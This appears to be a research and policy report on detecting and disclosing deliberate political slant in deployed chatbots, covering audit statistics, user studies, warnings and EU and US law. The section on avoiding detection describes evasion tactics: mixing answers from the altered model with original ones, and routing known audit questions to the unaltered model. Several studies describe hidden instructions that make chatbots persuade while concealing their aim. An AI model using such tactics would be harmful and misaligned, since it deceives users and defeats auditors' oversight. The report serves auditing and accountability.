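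The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.20, n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 distinct questions for each model, not repeats of a few. The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Asking both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question usually reduces the number needed.

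Smaller changes take far more questions to detect, since halving the change roughly quadruples the number needed. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 questions per model. Changes in slant are often small, because a deployer may slightly shift the emphasis of many answers without turning any into refusals. If graders score slant on a scale and the average moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the auditor needs about 1,600 questions per model to detect it.

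Grading errors further raise the number of questions an auditor needs. Pan and Xu's accuracy grades agreed with human judgments 83% of the time. If a grader makes mistakes at that rate in both directions, true rates of 10% and 20% will look like 23.6% and 30.2%, and the auditor will need about 700 questions instead of 200 to tell them apart. Few subjects offer that many distinct questions, so an audit of one border dispute can reliably detect only a large change.

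Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who tests every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the service never changes. With a threshold of 0.1%, the chance falls to about 5%, but each test then needs more questions to keep the same power. The auditor can also treat a first alarm as provisional and repeat the test with new questions.

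### Innocent reasons for a difference

Even a difference too large to be chance may have nothing to do with politics.

| Cause | Why the answers differ | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The model picks its words partly at random | Test the same service twice on one day and see how much the results vary |
| Compression | Rounding the weights shifts the probabilities | Compress the reference model in the same way |
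| Routing | The service sends some requests to another model | Repeat the test at different times and look for two distinct kinds of answer |
| Live search | The search returns new pages or ranks them differently | Turn search off, or save the sources cited in each answer |
| Ordinary updates | The company replaces the model or its software | Read the change notices and test unrelated subjects as well |

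A service can accidentally change how it routes requests. In 2025, software faults at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's responses for weeks before the company noticed. At the worst point, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues.

Live search causes particular trouble in political tests because political news changes daily. Live search may explain the shift in NurAI's answers about China's human rights reputation. An auditor who can't turn search off should question the service and a comparable chatbot on the same days. If both change their answers after an election, the news is the likely reason.

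Questions about neutral subjects, such as cookery or arithmetic, help test for most of these causes. If only the political answers change, a general update is a poor explanation. That still doesn't prove that anyone intended the change, because compression has sometimes restored political censorship that a developer had removed.

### How a service can avoid detection

A deployer who expects an audit can use the altered model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of answers from a compressed model with 80% from the original, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a method for estimating the share of requests sent to another model from text alone. But mixing limits what the deployer gains, because if a chatbot slants one answer in five, the rest still reflect the original model's politics.

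A service can also detect known test questions and send only those to the unaltered model. Public question sets are vulnerable to this, especially if every question starts with the same words, as Pan and Xu's do. An auditor can reduce the risk by writing new questions, phrasing them as ordinary users would, and sending them from several accounts. A deployer can also withhold token probabilities or the temperature setting, which rules out some of the best tests. Withholding them isn't suspicious in itself, because many honest deployers do it.

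### Asking the chatbot what it is

The simplest test is to ask a chatbot which model it is, but the answer is weak evidence. A model has no access to a record of its origin. It gives a name learned in training or found in its instructions, and either may be wrong. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. Google's Gemini Pro, for example, identified itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin.

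Researchers disagree about why this happens. Li and colleagues found that the outputs of models that misidentified themselves differed clearly from those of the models they named, and concluded that the connection was a hallucination. Pasquini and colleagues attribute many such errors to training on other models' answers, typically OpenAI's. This fits Li and colleagues' evidence, because a model can learn another model's name from training examples and still write differently. In either case, the name a model gives doesn't show whose weights the service runs.

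A correct answer is usually vague, too. In Cai and colleagues' tests, models correctly named their family or developer but almost never their size. A deployer can also override the answer with one line in the system prompt. When Cai and colleagues told three other companies' models that they were Meta's Llama, the models identified themselves correctly much less often.

*STEMMA* (2026) reports that when models misidentified their developer, they mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A wrong claim to be ChatGPT is therefore especially weak evidence of a model's origin. America.gov's "I am Qwen" reply is a less common mistake, so it is a somewhat better reason to investigate, but it isn't proof.

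False answers can still help with fingerprinting. Pasquini and colleagues found "Who created you?" to be one of their more useful prompts, because a model tends to give the same wrong answer under different system prompts. The auditor can compare the reply with those of known models whether or not it is true.

### No reliable outside test for steering

No test appears to reliably detect a steering vector from a service's answers alone. The closest work, *Steering Awareness* (2025), fine-tunes a model to detect when someone has added a vector to its activations. An outside auditor can't do this because it requires retraining the model the deployer runs.

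If a deployer steers every answer, comparing the service's outputs with the original model's may reveal a difference, but fine-tuning or a system prompt could produce the same one. Adarsh and colleagues found that steered answers were more often ambiguous and contradictory, but a small or heavily compressed model may produce such answers without steering. Steering can also vary by user, so an auditor may never receive the answers that voters get. To establish that a deployer uses steering, an investigator needs access to the server, the deployer's records or someone who worked on the system.

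## Whether users notice, and whether telling them helps

People rarely test a political chatbot before deciding how far to believe its answers. If they could easily spot a slant, a deployer who changed a model's political defaults would gain little and soon face complaints. Researchers have given people slanted models without disclosing the slant, then measured how many noticed it and how much their opinions or choices changed. Most used hidden instructions to create the slant, so their results don't show whether people would notice steering or fine-tuning more often.

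### Writing and deciding with a slanted model

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue. The researchers used hidden prompts to instruct GPT-3 to explain either why social media is good or why it is bad. They also tried fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models did not express the intended opinion consistently. Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the position it promoted as those who wrote alone. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant argued in favour of social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those with no assistant.

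Few of the writers noticed the slant. Only 10% of those the assistant agreed with disputed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it contradicted. This comparison is approximate, because people reported their earlier opinions only after the task, when the assistant had already influenced some of their replies.

A later study, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, had 2,582 participants and covered subjects such as standardised testing, the death penalty and fracking. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the study's first experiment, opinions moved towards the assistant's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list moved opinions less. Most participants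 again called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested conversation instead of writing. They had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk to GPT-3.5. Hidden text added to each message made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants divided a city's spare funds among four services, discussed the split with the model and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The conversations averaged five exchanges.

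In the other task, people formed opinions on obscure subjects, and the slanted models again often shifted those opinions. On subjects that liberals usually support, however, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral model also moved both parties' supporters in a liberal direction.

Of the participants who used a slanted model, 54% said it was likely or definitely biased. That is weak evidence that they could detect bias, because two answers counted as "yes" and two as "no", so random guessing would have scored about 50%. Those who noticed the bias changed their views about as much as those who didn't, although Fisher and colleagues caution that the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference.

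Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured noticing more carefully in a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Some used a search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of its users chose one. When it had hidden instructions to promote them, 61.2% chose one, and only 22% of that group reported any bias or steering. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

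In another group, the instructions also told the chatbot to hide its aim. Only 15% noticed, but concealment also reduced the chatbot's influence, and the share choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%. People probably change their choice of book more easily than their political opinions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to politics. The low rate of noticing is more relevant to politics, because users of a political chatbot can't see its instructions either.

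### Seeing a slant and knowing where it came from

A user who correctly notices a slant still doesn't know that the deployer altered the model. In these experiments, nobody asked participants whether someone had changed the model after its release, or gave them an original and an altered version to tell apart. Jakesch and colleagues asked whether the suggestions were balanced, Fisher and colleagues asked whether the model was biased, and Salvi and colleagues asked whether the system had steered the shopper.

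That gap matters because people also see slant in models that no deployer has altered. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Someone who finds a chatbot left-wing may only be seeing the defaults its developer gave it.

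Users can also make the opposite mistake, because a chatbot that seems fair on one country's politics may be heavily censored on another's. On average, the raters saw models from Google and DeepSeek as close to neutral. But the questions were about American disputes such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, so the raters did not see how DeepSeek's models discuss Tiananmen Square.

An alteration can make a model seem less slanted. When the researchers prompted models to take a neutral stance, readers found the answers less biased and of higher quality. A user trying to identify the altered model by its apparent bias would probably have picked the original. Hall points out that an answer that seems neutral to people may still be factually wrong.

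### What a single user can see

An auditor can compare a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model, but an ordinary user can judge them only by their own knowledge and opinions. This may be why participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment noticed the slant three times as often when it went against their own views. A government chatbot that repeats what most citizens already believe about a border dispute will therefore draw few complaints, however one-sided it is.

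Refusals are the easiest change to notice. A user who asks who won an election and is told the chatbot can't discuss politics knows something is missing. They can reword the question, ask about another country or try another chatbot. Journalists noticed the change in America.gov quickly because they could compare its refusals with its earlier answers. But a refusal doesn't show whether the deployer, a filter or the base model caused it.

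Users can notice an omission only if they already know the missing fact, and people often ask a chatbot because they don't. Harrison cites an Alibaba model's answer arguing for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. American readers saw the answer as left-leaning, probably because they knew the arguments it left out. The study also helped them by showing answers from different models in pairs, which most users don't see. A reader new to the subject who saw only that answer might have found nothing wrong with it.

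A model can also slant an answer by stressing some considerations over others. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasion techniques between their slanted and neutral models, but the conservative model emphasised security more often and the liberal one emphasised equality more often. Each point may be reasonable on its own, so users may not find any false statements that would alert them to the slant.

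*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that users of some Chinese models get incomplete answers more often than refusals. DeepSeek answered the vast majority of sensitive prompts, but it often left out relevant facts and evaluations. Its final answers also differed significantly from the reasoning it had written beforehand. Users can therefore check the answer against the reasoning, unless the deployer hides the reasoning.

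People are better at spotting influence when the wording is blatant. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studied how people responded to 11 scenarios of manipulative chatbot behaviour. Many participants doubted the neutrality of a politically slanted answer about an election, and one called it manipulation. Invented credentials and an overconfident tone also made people suspicious, but a careful deployer can avoid all of these signs.

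### Labels and warnings

If users can't detect a slant, a deployer could tell them about it. Experiments have tested several kinds of notice, including a simple statement that a text comes from an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy. They told some readers that an expert AI wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

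Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two notices by having 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw an "AI-generated" label in the European Union's design. A second saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue and the instruction to conceal its aim. A third saw no notice.

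Other researchers tried warning people about bias or persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasise one side. Their two experiments had 3,208 participants, nearly all of whom talked to a chatbot that argued against their view. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. Salvi and colleagues warned some shoppers about promotion and labelled the sponsored books, and Williams-Ceci's team told some writers that the assistant was biased.

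| What the notice told people | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote this text | Gallegos and colleagues | No significant change in persuasion, which averaged 9.7 points out of 100 |
| You are talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None; opinions moved 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without |
| These books are sponsored | Salvi and colleagues | 55.5% chose one instead of 61.2%, not a significant difference |
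| This writing assistant is biased | Williams-Ceci's team, reported by Dolan | No reduction |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% less persuasion |
| Chatbots can be prompted to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 46% less persuasion |
| This chatbot's aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About half; opinions moved 6.3 points instead of 12.6 |

AI labels do so little partly because chatbot users already know they are talking to an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98–99% of people in every group knew this, whether or not they saw a label. But this can't explain Gallegos and colleagues' result. Only 31% of their readers who saw no label thought an AI had written the text, so the label was news to many people. Readers who saw it still found the argument just as convincing, perhaps because knowing that an AI wrote an argument is not much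 of a reason to reject it.

Images are different, because knowing that an AI made a picture is a reason to doubt that the event happened. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. These results are therefore poor support for putting the same label on a political chatbot.

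Notices about a chatbot's aims or loyalties worked better, perhaps because they gave people a reason to argue. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that participants who got the strongest warning wrote more and pushed back harder. This may also explain why warnings failed with shoppers, who lose little by taking a promoted book, and with people writing essays, who are busy with their own sentences. No study has tested this explanation directly.

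Telling users more doesn't necessarily help. Orchinik and Rand also told some participants which side their chatbot would take, which added no significant protection. But only their smaller experiment, with 1,216 people, tested this, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's fuller notice covered the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal, so their result doesn't show which part mattered.

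Warnings can also make people less likely to accept accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to stay truthful while correcting an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among people who got no warning, 34% abandoned the misconception, compared with 22% of those who got the strongest warning. The strongest warning also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots, whereas Orchinik and Rand's more general warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI.

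Candour may also turn people against a deployer. People who read the persuasive chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it, while the plain AI label had no such effect. A deployer who can choose the wording of a notice therefore has an incentive to use the wording that helps users least.

Telling people about the influence afterwards seems to undo little of it. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their chosen book for a dollar, then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the groups whose chatbot had promoted books, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, and most of those who had first kept it kept it again. In Williams-Ceci's study, telling writers about the bias straight after the task did not reduce the shift in their opinions.

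None of these experiments tested a notice telling users that a deployer had changed an existing model's political answers. The warnings that worked came just before a chatbot argued openly for a position, so people knew what to resist. A user who has been told that a chatbot may be slanted has no such argument to resist when a fluent answer leaves out a fact. A notice that names the affected subjects might prompt users to check other sources, but this is untested.

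### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Most of these studies measured opinions minutes after a conversation or writing task that researchers paid people to complete. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether such effects also appear when people choose what to discuss. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Its default model was the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, and 72% of participants never switched to the alternative, Claude Sonnet 5.

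After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers added a hidden instruction to the system prompt for 1,422 participants and left the prompt unchanged for the rest. The instruction was to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these participants' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A separate group's opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much, after a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study.

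Lack of exposure explains part of the gap. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. But the estimated effect on those who received the intended argument was only 0.068 standard deviations. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

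Users noticed this slant only faintly. Compared with users of the unaltered version, they rated the chatbot about 0.12 points more biased and 0.13 points more intent on persuading them, on five-point scales. They trusted it just as much and used it just as often, though they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasion, so people without that warning might notice even less.

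Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger. Their conclusion is convincing for a chatbot that has to work its message into conversations about other things. But a change to political defaults affects the answer whenever a user asks about the subject, so its influence depends on how often people ask. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's count that politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. The share is probably higher for a chatbot that a ministry offers for questions about the government.

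An earlier test on the same platform measured how long the effects last. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised social media's effect on mental health or gave both sides. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to a statistically insignificant 0.03 by about nine weeks after the researchers removed the chatbot's instructions.

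A deployer who leaves a slant in place can keep renewing its effect, and no experiment here shows how large the effect would become. The weekly surveys on basic income showed no build-up over time, but even the third of participants expected to give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks.

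## What the law already requires deployers to disclose

Users seldom detect a slant on their own, so whether they learn of one depends largely on what the deployer has to disclose. For example, a company could download an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tune it on 40 million tokens of text so that it takes one government's side in a border dispute, and add a system prompt with the same aim. It could then offer the public a free chatbot under its own brand without disclosing any of this.

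As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law that requires a company to tell users it changed a model's political answers. Several rules come close, and a company that sold its chatbot to a US federal agency would have to disclose much more. Chinese law might require such changes.

### What the EU requires of a chatbot

The EU's main law on the subject is the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. An American or Malaysian company with a European service therefore has the same duties as a French one.

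The Act uses "deployer" in a narrow sense, for someone who uses an AI system in their work. Someone who develops a system, or has one developed, and launches it under their own name is a "provider". The company in the example is therefore the provider of its chatbot, even though somebody else trained the model. A ministry that commissions a chatbot and puts its own name on it is also a provider. A newspaper that uses the ministry's chatbot to draft articles is a deployer.

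Article 50 of the Act, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission lists its main duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to what the system generates. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this marking duty, so it now covers both old and new systems. Deployers must disclose that a published text on a matter of public interest came from an AI, unless a human reviewed it or took editorial control.

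None of these duties concerns the content of an answer. *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives as its first takeaway that people must know when AI is involved. The company can satisfy that with one line at the top of the chat window, and its users will still not know which model they are using or who decided what it should say about the border. A large company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the example company has little reason to break it.

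The European Commission has also written guidelines on Article 50, the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It approved their content on 20 July 2026, but under their covering note they apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. The duties in Article 50 do not depend on the guidelines.

An amendment to the EU's AI Act entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also softened the duty on staff training. Companies must support their employees' knowledge of AI but need not guarantee a particular level, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These changes do not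 alter the example company's legal position on political slant.

### The one-third threshold

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as Llama and Qwen. Their providers must document how they trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a provider loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use. A company that builds on an exempt model may therefore receive little documentation from the model's provider.

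Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider of a general-purpose model, with the same duties for the part they changed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when this happens. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training's computing as an indication of such a change. In its *General FAQ*, it says it expects modifiers to cross this line only in exceptional circumstances.

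The example company comes nowhere near it. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, the company's fine-tuning took

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations

If the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens, which is about what Meta reported for Llama 3, the original training took

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴, about 125,000 times what the company used. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so the ratio depends only on the amount of training text. To cross the threshold, the company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens.

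If the modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute fixed figures of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Even the lower figure, about 3.3 × 10²², is roughly 2,000 times what the company used.

Training that falls far below the EU threshold can change a model's politics. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, training Llama 2 on scripted articles shifted its answers and took about 10¹⁸ operations. Meta had trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, so the EU threshold for it would be about 5 × 10²² operations, or 50,000 times as much. Prompts, filters, document collections and steering vectors require no training of the model.

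The threshold is reasonable for its own purpose, since someone who adds a tiny fraction of the original computing is unlikely to make a model far more capable, though a serious change to its safeguards can still require little computing. The threshold is useless as a test for political reconfiguration. Lowering it would not help much, because a company above it would have to give documents to regulators and other businesses and a data summary to the public, but would not have to tell users how the model's political answers had changed.

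### Manipulation, elections and large platforms

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

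A hidden instruction to argue for one side might count as a deceptive technique, but a regulator would have more trouble showing that it changed people's decisions in a way that causes significant harm. The hidden instruction in Velez and colleagues' experiment barely moved opinions. Openly persuasive conversations have had much larger effects, but a changed opinion about a border is still some way from a harmful decision. The ban is a better fit for a chatbot that tells one party's supporters the wrong election date.

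The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if their purpose is to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and give deployers instructions that describe the system's limits. Those obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them. They depend on the system's intended purpose, so a system may fall outside the category if the company says it is only meant to explain a border claim.

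Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers online platforms, search engines and other services that carry or store their users' content. A chatbot that only writes its own answers does not fit these categories neatly, though one that searches the web may resemble a search engine. The law places extra duties on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. Each year, the companies that run them must assess how the service could harm civic discourse and elections, reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and publish a report. A company that slanted a chatbot built into such a service would arguably have to cover that in its assessment. Users might wait a long time for the report, and a small company would not have to write one.

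EU rules on political advertising, most of which have applied since October 2025, require political advertisements to carry a label naming the sponsor. The rules might cover a chatbot that a political party paid for, but it is unclear whether an answer to a user's question counts as an advertisement. EU consumer law is a more practical tool if a company makes claims about its product. A company that advertises a chatbot as unbiased while training it to take sides risks a complaint for misleading consumers.

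### What vendors must tell American agencies

The US government asks for much more when it is the customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for the language models agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking, which covers accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, under which developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". The second exception suggests that disclosure could make some slant acceptable, although the order does not define how accessible the judgments have to be.

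The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. In a memorandum to the heads of agencies, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, divides the information into a required minimum and an optional extra. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses;
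- a summary of the model, the system or its data, usually from the developer;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

The example company could supply all of these without revealing the slant. For instance, the summary might repeat the original developer's description of the unaltered model.

The optional list is much closer to what an auditor would want. Agencies can ask about system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, the results of bias tests and any training done outside the United States. They can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with another government's regulations, which could reveal a Chinese developer's content controls. If the vendor did not develop the model, agencies can ask about the vendor's own fine-tuning, system prompts, classifiers and filters. An agency that asked these questions would learn about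 everything the example company did, if the company answered honestly. The memorandum says agencies may want this information for models that face the public, but leaves the decision to them.

Agencies also need not apply the rules to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, though they should check such models against the two principles before use. An agency that downloads a derivative of Qwen therefore has to investigate the model itself. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a weakness because a vendor can choose questions on which its model does well.

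The information also goes to the agency, not the public. If the General Services Administration (GSA) bought the two models behind the America.gov chatbot, the suppliers must give it the required documents. But if government staff wrote an instruction telling the chatbot to avoid the 2020 election, the memorandum does not require them to announce it. A journalist could request the instruction under freedom of information law, and the agency could look for an exemption that lets it refuse.

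### A stronger clause at the Department of Energy

Individual agencies write their own contract terms, and the Department of Energy's fit the example closely. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. The clause comes close to defining political defaults, and it creates a legal duty that the system's default answers not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective.

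The contractor must give written notice before making a material change to the model, its training data or its content controls that is reasonably likely to affect neutrality. If the government asks, the contractor must also describe the system prompts that materially affect the model. A contractor that offers a derivative of someone else's model must report, on request, how it modified the model and how it expects the changes to affect behaviour and bias. If the contractor breaks the clause and does not correct the problem in time, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

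The clause also binds subcontractors, so a vendor cannot avoid it by having another firm do the fine-tuning. It doesn't yet apply to management and operating contracts, the kind under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. It would be hard to enforce against a subtle slant, because the contractor runs the bias tests and the department would need hundreds of questions to detect a small change on its own.

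GSA has proposed a wider rule for the contracts it manages. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that the rule would apply where a language model processes government data. Its requirements would cover the whole supply chain, including developers and service providers that have no contract with the government. By August 2026, GSA had received more than 75 comments on the proposal.

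Many of the objections concern open-weight models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia argued that a developer who only publishes weights cannot meet obligations to a customer it has never dealt with, so the rule would exclude open-weight models from government work. The data company Palantir objected to being responsible for models it does not control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. A contractors' association wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

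These are fair objections to making a contractor answer for Meta's or Alibaba's training. They are much weaker against requiring the contractor to disclose its own changes, because a company always knows or can find out what it put in its own system prompt and training examples. The Department of Energy's clause on derivative models calls for only that disclosure.

### Which model is inside the product

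Some American rules depend on where a model comes from. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). To apply such a ban to a derivative model, an agency first has to identify the model it was built from.

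The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China investigated Chinese open-weight models from April to November 2026. A Homeland Security Committee statement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), says the inquiry covers where the models come from and how companies repackage and deploy them. In the foreword to the final report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the two chairmen warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products "without disclosing its origin".

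The report used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as case studies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb's customer support assistant, which runs on customised versions of Qwen, handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had approved 25 families of Chinese models and deployed them in more than a trivial way. Anysphere makes Cursor and Composer 2, which is based on Kimi. The coverage mentions no allegation that any of the three broke the law.

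One of the report's five groups of recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". Of the 12 recommendations, the two most relevant to that aim are a standard for recording a model's provenance and an AI bill of materials, which lists the components in an AI product. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees also want systematic evaluations of Chinese models. They would bar those models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the federal ban would also cover the government's own systems and allow narrow waivers.

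None of this is law. If Congress adopted it, buyers would find it much easier to identify a reference model. But a bill of materials that names "Qwen3" need not include the system prompt, and an American company that slanted an American model could comply fully without disclosing the slant. The same is true of a bill that Congress was considering in September 2026 to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*, 2026).

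### American consumer law and state laws

A company that sells only to the public has none of these contractual duties. The main federal law it must follow is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. The clearest breach would be a false statement about the product. For example, the reseller whose "GPT-4o-mini" looked more like a Qwen model had made a specific claim that an investigator could test.

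"Unbiased" is harder to test. A court might treat it as a boast that nobody takes literally, or might accept the company's argument that its view of the border is correct. Silence is even harder to challenge, because an omission is usually deceptive only if it makes the company's other statements misleading. If the example company makes no claims about its chatbot's politics, it probably faces little risk under this law. The Federal Trade Commission also has no general authority over government agencies, so it could not regulate a ministry's or department's chatbot.

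State consumer laws are similar, and politicians have already tried to use them against chatbots. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some of their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He argued that the rankings might be deceptive. The case shows the risk of broad deception claims, since an official who dislikes a chatbot's opinion can call it a false statement of fact.

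Most state chatbot laws deal with whether users know they are talking to a machine. Maine requires a notice if a reasonable consumer might mistake a company's chatbot for a person, and Texas requires state agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with AI. California bans using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about its artificial identity. A company can comply with all three laws by labelling its chatbot as AI.

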